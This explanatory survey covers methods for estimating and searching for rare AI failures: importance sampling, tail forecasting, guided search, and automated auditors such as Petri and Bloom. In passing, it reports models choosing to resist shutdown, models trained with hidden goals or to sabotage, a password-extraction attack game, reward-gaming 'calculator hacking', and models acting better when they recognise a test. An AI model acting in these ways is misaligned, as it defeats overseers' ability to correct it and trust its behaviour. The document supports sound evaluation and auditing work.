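Importance sampling requires access that outsiders rarely have. The evaluator must be able to alter the model or build another suitable proposal distribution, and must know the exact probability that the original model gives to each text under the sampling settings that users get. A developer can do this for its own model, but a customer who only receives text can't. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer.

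Long outputs are a more basic problem, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole output differ by a factor of about 117 at 50 tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ at 500. Real differences partly cancel, but a few enormous weights can still dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. An agent's output can be many thousands of tokens long, and in a conversation the evaluator must also simulate the user.

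Every estimate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer with a weight near 1 in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises by about 0.001, which is a thousand times a true risk of one in a million.

Nobody can check these methods' estimates where they are most needed, and this limit is the hardest to remove. Yang and colleagues calculate that plain sampling would take about 100 billion outputs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. They could check their results only because single-token events have a shortcut, which also makes importance sampling unnecessary for those events. Dangerous advice can take countless forms with no words in common, so success with single tokens is only indirect evidence that the method would find most of them.

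An evaluator who has no reference value can build several proposal models in different ways and compare their estimates. If one estimate is 100 times another, the lower one probably missed a form of the failure, since an omission lowers the estimate in most runs. The evaluator can calculate the weights that failures from one proposal model would have had under the other, and very large weights show which forms the other model rarely produces. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence, because proposal models built from similar examples can easily miss the same forms.

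## Can a small test forecast the worst cases in a large deployment?

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a query the evaluator already has. After release, a model may receive millions of queries that nobody tested, and the riskiest of these will probably be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast how much riskier they will be. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

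The forecast uses each query's probability of failure, p, which is informative even when a test contains no failures. Queries with p = 10⁻⁶ and p = 10⁻¹² will both almost certainly get a harmless answer when sampled once, but the first is a million times as likely to fail. If the highest values of p follow a regular upward trend as a test grows, an evaluator can extrapolate that trend to the size of a deployment.

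### Fitting the line

The evaluator takes four steps, using natural logarithms:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the log of its rank fraction. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score has a rank fraction of about 1/1,000 and the tenth highest about 10/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares and extend it to smaller fractions.

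The line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, whose log is −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives a forecast of p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))), which is always between 0 and 1.

Jones and colleagues write log n − b in their final formula, which doesn't follow from the previous step. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the method independently in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, write log n + b. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since it would change the forecast in the example below from 0.04% to 99%.

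Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 4.5 and then 3.375, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 10^−3.375, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Number of queries | Risk of the riskiest query |
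|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

### Why the line might be straight

The motivation comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that limit must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the limit for their scores belongs to the Gumbel family. A Gumbel variable exceeds a high value x with probability of about exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β set its position and spread. The log of this probability is approximately a straight line in x, with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

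The theorem doesn't determine which family applies, and the team chose Gumbel by analogy. When developers train language models with more computation, the log of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of the computation. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for that query might fall with n in the same way. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the line depends on experiments.

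Even if the Gumbel assumption is right, the line can be wrong when extended to the rare cases that matter. The normal distribution satisfies the assumption, but its tail is curved. One value in 100 lies above 2.33 and one in 1,000 above 3.09, so a straight line puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, when the correct figure is 4.26. A line would overestimate the risk if the scores had a tail like this, and underestimate it if the tail curved the other way.

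### Three deployment risks

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n deployment queries. The forecast is the value of p that corresponds to Q(n).
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. The evaluator reads it off the line in the other direction. In the example above, about one query in 6.6 million has a p above 1%.
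- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. The team simulates it by drawing values of p from the test results for common queries and from the line for rarer ones.

The risk from the worst single query can differ enormously from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across the deployment. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failure, the worst-query risk is 10⁻⁵ and no query exceeds a 1% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000, or 63%. Someone worried about a single catastrophic answer needs the aggregate risk, while worst-query risk matters more if a user can find a bad query and repeat it.

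### Results on Claude models

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its estimate of the tail.

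| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from about 2.0 to 1.3.

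The straight line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. A random set of n queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one above Q(n), so even someone who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate more often than not. The straight line's 34% therefore indicates a clear tendency to overestimate. Jones and colleagues compare it with a benchmark of 50%, which is too low because it assumes that an unbiased method would underestimate only half the time.

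Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this tendency to the rank fractions. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but averaged on a log scale, it is about 1.8 times as rare. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast. A developer can't rely on the resulting overestimate of risk as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail.

To study ordinary use, the team also generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The straight-line forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But the two methods did about equally well when the team averaged over groups of ten questions.

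Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. The team used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better most often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Stand-ins for p

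In the main experiments on worst-query risk, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The software can compute this in a single run, but a query may make harmful answers likely while leaving that exact sentence very unlikely. In that case, even an accurate forecast of p is a poor guide to the risk of harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 or 500 answers per query and counting how many contained a relevant keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted 75% of the cases where the highest p rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the deployment. The small error is encouraging, but this was an easier task. The deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and sampling a few hundred answers can only detect fairly large values of p, which leaves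 less room for errors of many factors of ten. A keyword is also an imperfect sign of useful instructions.

Importance sampling could estimate p more accurately with less compute, and Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict worst-case risk on unseen queries. But the set of queries that stood in for deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set, and both sets consisted of paraphrases of the same requests.

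### Ten data points

The fitted line depends on very few queries. In the worked example, about one in five tests of 1,000 queries would include a query with p of at least 10⁻⁵. If the riskiest query had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, a line through the same one-in-100 value would give a worst-query risk of 1.1% for 100,000 queries, about 26 times the original forecast. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

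Ten points are also too few to show whether the tail is straight. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a related method that estimates a shape parameter, which is zero for a straight tail and positive when high scores are more common than a straight line implies. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small language model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter of its toxicity scores by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a goodness-of-fit test, and its estimates used the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use.

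By the formula Zhou uses, a shape estimated from ten points would have a standard error of about 0.3. The straight-line method avoids this noise by assuming a shape of zero, but its forecast is sensitive to that assumption. In the worked example, if the true shape were 0.3 and the slope at one in 1,000 were unchanged, the riskiest query in 100,000 would have a p of about 2% instead of 0.04%.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large forecasting errors on real prompts. They used 85,601 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. They defined risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts based on 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's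 forecast was worst, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

This was a harsh test, because the ten highest of 44 scores are nearly a quarter of the data, too large a share to count as a tail. But more data didn't consistently make the forecast more accurate. On a similar score for Qwen3-0.6B, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The forecast was also too high on several other scores, probably because the line can rise above the scores' upper limit.

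### Queries unlike those in the test

More test data of the same kind can reduce the noise, but the forecast also fails if the deployment contains a kind of failure that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language in which the model's safety training doesn't work, and half of these queries produce a severe failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these queries, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The forecast would then be badly wrong even if the ten highest test scores lay on a perfect line. By the 3/n rule, a kind of query missing from the test could account for up to about 300 of the 100,000.

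Like the 3/n rule, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study what happens when this is false. People who want a harmful answer keep the wordings that nearly worked and change them, so their queries aren't drawn at random. Ordinary users' queries also change as they learn what a model can do and start using it for new tasks.

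Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a shift in a game where Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. They fitted the line to 44 prompts from the mildest family of attacks, then used harsher families as the deployment. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the typical error rose from about 1.8 orders of magnitude without the shift to 3.7 with it. No mild prompt had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, while prompts that a search algorithm had optimised had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords.

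If risky queries will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, an evaluator can allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 340. Someone has to justify the factor of ten, though, and no finite factor covers a kind of query that the test population doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which handles gradual change better than a sudden new attack.

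Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that a line fitted to a small set of queries correctly predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In the password game, without the shift, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error about threefold and kept replies normal. The training requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, and they tested it only on the kinds of query used in training. A model could also learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training.

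## How can evaluators search for severe failures, and what does a search prove?

A search can give a developer specific failures to study and fix, which a forecast of how often a model will fail can't. In a search, the evaluator chooses each test because there is some reason to expect a failure. That reason may come from how weaker versions of the system failed, from a program trained to predict failures, or from a second model that chooses each new test based on the tested model's answers.

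### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a simulated humanoid robot's chance of falling from its starting position. The finished robot fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so even 300,000 attempts would contain only about three falls, too few to train the predictor. The team instead used records from earlier in the robot's training, when it fell often, and gave the predictor the stage of training as an extra input.

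This works if the earlier versions fail from the same positions as the finished robot, only more often. Suppose the risk of a fall is g(position) × h(version), where g measures how hard the position is and h how weak the version is. The earlier versions give the predictor plenty of falls to learn g from. Even if it gets h badly wrong for the finished robot, every prediction is off by the same factor, so the ranking of positions doesn't change. The search uses only this ranking, since the software draws a batch of random positions, runs the robot from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new batch until the robot falls.

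The team also tested a simulated car, for which hitting a wall counted as a failure. These are the median numbers of attempts needed to find one failure, over five versions of each system:

| System | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The savings in time were smaller, at 27-fold for the car and 61-fold for the humanoid, because training the predictor also takes time.

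Finding one failure is easier than measuring the failure rate, because a search can succeed while missing every other kind of failure. To measure the rate, the team tested each position in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk, then used importance weights to correct for the uneven testing. Relative to its natural frequency, a position with 100 times the predicted risk of another was tested ten times as often. This method reduced the number of attempts needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate, 95% of the time, 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid.

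If the finished system fails in a way that its earlier versions never did, their records contain no examples of that failure for the predictor to learn from. This is a bigger worry for language models than for a robot that only has to stand, because a new model may be able to give usable instructions for something its predecessors couldn't describe at all.

### Searching image generators

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, searched for simple requests that image generators get wrong. They listed 758 things to draw, such as dogs and screwdrivers, and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. The search began with each thing alone, then added one attribute, then a second, which gave about 7.36 million possible prompts. The generator made 25 images for each prompt tested, and a language model that can read images answered multiple-choice questions about their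 contents. A prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers matched the request.

Testing every prompt would have taken about 184 million images, so the team used two shortcuts. If a generator fails on "dog", the search skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt about dogs. The search also uses a predictor, retrained as results arrive, to pick the prompts most likely to fail and test them first. This roughly doubled the search speed. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older public generator, the team could find 10,000 failing two-attribute prompts by testing about 12,500.

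SDXL Turbo is the better of the two generators, but the search found more failing prompts for it (439,942) than for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (247,430). Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed more often on short prompts, so the search skipped more of its long ones. On things with no attributes, where the search skipped nothing, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of 758 and SDXL Turbo on 91. Newer generators also failed in smaller case studies. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one.

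The team attributes many of the failures to scarce training data. In a sample of one million captions from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training set, the things and attributes the model drew badly were rarer on average than the rest, but it also failed on some fairly common ones, such as "badminton" and "sensor". The evidence is a correlation, and the team accepts that adding data might not fix a failure it attributes to scarce data.

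The number of failures also depends on the judge, whose labels matched people's for 96% of the things and about 85% of the attributes. Suppose 85% of a prompt's images are correct, which is enough to pass. A judge that rejected a tenth of the correct images and made no other mistakes would score the prompt at 76.5%, which is too low to pass.

A search like this can find only failures that involve the listed concepts. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided writing a list. They took 10,000 real images with captions and had four generators make a new image from each caption. A vision network extracted features from every image, real or generated, and a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, described each image's features as a mixture of a few items from a set of 32,000. The autoencoder learns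 these items from real images, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. If a concept is much weaker on average in a generator's images than in the real ones, the generator tends to leave it out.

The generators left out concepts such as bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents, and overproduced palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show the largest differences, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation. Some of the differences come from captions that don't mention everything in the picture, so a missing concept doesn't always mean the generator can't draw it. The team also acknowledges that 10,000 images may contain too few examples of rare concepts, and that the method misses any concept the vision network represents poorly.

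Both studies are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Chen and colleagues count a prompt as a success even if up to a fifth of the answers are wrong, and Bohacek and colleagues compare averages, which a failure in one image out of 10,000 would hardly change. Neither study weights failures by harm.

### Keeping a probability during the search

A directed search normally can't show how often a model fails, because the evaluator chose tests that were likely to produce failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) still estimates a probability of failure by first defining a distribution of prompts and then searching it with multilevel splitting. The method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

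Splitting requires small random changes, which RARETRAP makes to a list of 200 random numbers that determines the prompt, instead of to the text. A fixed formula turns the numbers into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the *surrogate*, represents its tokens. The software replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. At each level, it keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe answers and varies their numbers.

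The team studied two behaviours that waste computing power. One was answering at a length of 20,000 tokens or more. The other was repetition so heavy that almost every short sequence in the answer is a repeat. They tested ten openly available models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they estimated these probabilities:

| Model | Very long answer | Heavy repetition |
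|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
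| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 0.034% | not tested |

These figures are high because the prompts are strange. The method doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and the team says the results are not estimates of how often users would see these behaviours. The figures also depend heavily on the surrogate. When the team built the prompts from Nemotron-Nano-9B's own tokens, the model's probability of a very long answer rose from 0.93% to 54.5%.

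Claude's figure includes the 73% of random prompts that the provider's safety filter blocked, and a blocked prompt can't produce a long answer. Among the prompts that passed the filter, the probability would be about 0.12%.

The team compared RARETRAP with plain random sampling in four cases where they could use both. In each case, RARETRAP's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover. The rarest event in the table has a probability of about one in 3,000, which makes it hundreds of thousands of times as common as the one-in-a-billion events that Yang and colleagues measured with importance sampling.

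### Automated auditors

Conversations are harder to search than single prompts because each message depends on the last reply. AI companies now use language models to search them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives an *auditor* model a short instruction, such as to play a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. The auditor plays the user, simulates any software the tested model tries to use, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic tested 14 models with the 111 instructions included in the first release.

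According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

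Petri looks for unexpected behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that tests for one behaviour the researcher has chosen. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and writes an analysis of it.
2. A model invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the tested model, playing the user and simulating any software.
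4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

To check Bloom, the team used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and compared each altered model with the ordinary one over 50 conversations. Bloom distinguished the two models for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the altered one. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. These are good results for behaviour that appears in many conversations, but 40 transcripts are far too few to show how often the judge would be wrong about a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000.

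Whether Bloom finds anything can also depend on which model is used in the third stage. One altered model had a trait called "increasing pep". It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points higher when other models did.

Auditors do worse when they don't know what to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated a model trained to have a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its runs, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, at least one of every four would be correct 43% of the time, so probably either the agent repeated the same mistakes across runs or the pooling step discarded correct answers.

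For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. With so few models, the error rates could be high. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

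### From one failure to a rate

A single confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way. It is weak evidence of how often the model does so, because the search may have tried thousands of unusual queries to find it. The failure rate within a search is also weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 56% of the prompts that Chen and colleagues tested, but those prompts were random combinations of things and attributes, which few users ask for. Gupta and colleagues note that they generally don't know how common a behaviour is in the models they test.

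Anthropic says that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms but that comparisons between models are generally informative. That may be true when evaluators run a fresh search the same way on every model. The claim about comparisons is less safe for tests chosen because an earlier model failed them.

OpenAI keeps lists of real prompts that once made its models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these lists predict whether each type of misbehaviour will become more or less common when OpenAI releases a new model. For types whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the lists were right 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The team also had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations and counted the failures.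 Predictions from these counts were right 92% of the time for the same types. Both percentages are rough because the comparison covers only nine types of disallowed content over a few releases, but the gap between them is large.

Sampling conversations at random doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a misbehaviour it calls calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. OpenAI attributes most of the error to differences between the simulated software tools and the real ones.

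### Old failures

A list of past failures can mislead evaluators because a new version of the model may fix many of them but introduce others. Suppose a model fails on 100 of a million queries, and its developer puts all 100 on a list. The next version fails on 20 of them and on 200 others. Failures on the list have fallen by 80%, but the overall failure rate has risen from 100 to 220 per million.

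Uesato and colleagues saw this when they restarted their systems from situations that had caused failures during training. For the car, fewer than 20 of those situations could still occur under the test conditions, and none caused a crash. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of the positions that had made it fall during training, though it still fell from others.

A list made for one model may not suit another either. Bohacek and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 over- and underproduced much the same concepts, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlations between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two generators from other families were only 0.41 and 0.46. Language models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic.

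Old failures are still worth keeping, because they are a cheap way to check whether a known fault has returned.

### Searches that find nothing

If a model produces 10,000 clean outputs on random queries, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. The rule gives no limit when a predictor or an auditor chose the queries, because the search may have avoided the ones on which the model fails. A clean result from such a search is informative only if the evaluator knows how likely the search was to find a failure that exists.

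Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a search that never reports a goal that isn't there. If the search detects 13% of hidden goals, an empty result lowers the probability only to 0.5 × 0.87 / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5), or 47%. If it detects 42%, the probability falls to 37%. Even these figures assume that a real hidden goal would be as easy to find as the one the researchers planted, and nobody can check that for a goal they don't know about.

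Evaluators can more easily state what a search covered when it works through a fixed list, but the result then applies only to that list. Chen and colleagues' vocabulary contains about 90% of the things and attributes in four existing sets of image prompts and captions. But each of their prompts describes one kind of thing with at most two attributes, so finding no failures would not show how a model handles a prompt such as "a dog chasing a cat".

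An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of test. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If 5,000 random queries and 5,000 guided ones produce no failures, the random half still supports an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate, and the guided half had a much better chance of finding the kinds of failure that the predictor can recognise.

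## Does realistic output show that a model understands what it produces?

A guided search for failures needs a way to predict where a model will go wrong. People often judge this informally from how the output reads. If a chatbot writes fluently about drug doses, they assume it understands them and expect few dangerous mistakes. This assumption is usually fair for a human author, because someone who knew nothing about dosing would struggle to write a convincing page about it. But a generative model learns from a huge number of convincing pages, and might be able to produce another without the knowledge a person would need.

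*Statistical realism* is the degree to which a model's outputs are indistinguishable from real examples. It may not be possible to define this precisely for a single picture, but people and programs can try to tell generated examples from real ones. *Understanding* has no agreed definition, but a testable one is the ability to use a concept correctly across tasks, including answering questions about the model's own outputs and predicting what would happen next. With this definition, an evaluator can measure realism on some tasks and understanding on others, then check whether models that do well on the realism tasks also do well on the understanding tasks.

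### Learning form without meaning

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful reply, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

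The octopus argument contains a claim about definitions and a prediction. If meaning requires a link to things outside language, then a system trained only on text lacks it by definition, even if the system gives good advice about bears. The prediction is that such a system will fail when a request goes beyond the patterns it has learned. Only the prediction helps an evaluator, and it is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because few requests are as new to the model as the bear was to the octopus.

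The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from examples in *Statistics versus Understanding*. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus attributes this to statistical links between words such as "thirsty" and "absentmindedly" and phrases about death. His later examples come from image generators, which struggled to draw someone using their left hand or a watch showing a time other than 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements.

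Marcus accepts that the generators sometimes got the hand right, and other people found prompts that worked. He and his correspondents were looking for failures, so the examples can't show how often the generators fail. They do suggest testing requests that conflict with what is common in the training data. An evaluator can run these tests without deciding whether the model understands anything.

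### What prediction might require

The usual argument for understanding is that good prediction requires some internal model of the subject. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out both sides for video in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Supporters say that reliably predicting the next frame requires some grasp of how objects move and fall. Sceptics reply that a model can instead reproduce common patterns from its training videos. A model that only watches also can't intervene, as a child does with a toy, so it may be unable to tell causes from coincidences.

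Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning has to come from contact with objects. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, and that text contains a great deal of information about these relations. People also use many words for things they have never encountered or that don't exist. If they are right, training on text doesn't rule out understanding, though a particular model may not have learned the right relations.

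Researchers can look for an internal model directly in small, closed worlds. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the board and had not just memorised sequences of moves.

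*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result for models that generate directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but they often failed to treat two routes ending at the same junction as equivalent, even though the same onward journeys are possible from both. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist. Forced detours made the models much less reliable, though those trained on random routes coped better than those trained on efficient ones. So training on sequences can produce a useful internal model, but correct outputs on ordinary cases don't show how accurate it is.

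### Questions about a model's own output

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared producing an answer with understanding it. Their hypothesis is that if a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to some task, the person will be better at understanding them:

g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here g measures how well each generates answers, u measures understanding, and ε is some margin large enough to matter.

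In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same tasks in two forms, writing an answer and choosing the right one from a list. The team used 13 datasets, which included dialogue, summaries and commonsense questions. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to spot. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a document, it was right every time if the wrong summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time if their errors were subtle. People remained accurate in both cases.

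In the second experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. The fairest comparison would be with people answering questions about their own writing, but the team did not test this and assumed that people would be nearly perfect.

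The experiments on pictures are weaker evidence. Midjourney generated the images, but separate programs, such as CLIP and BLIP-2, answered the questions about them, so wrong answers can't show whether Midjourney understood its own images. West and colleagues also cite studies in which language models found errors and fabrications in their own outputs, so the gap between producing and checking is not universal. The two language models tested in the paper are old, and their scores are a poor guide to current models.

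### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if models misunderstand things in other ways.

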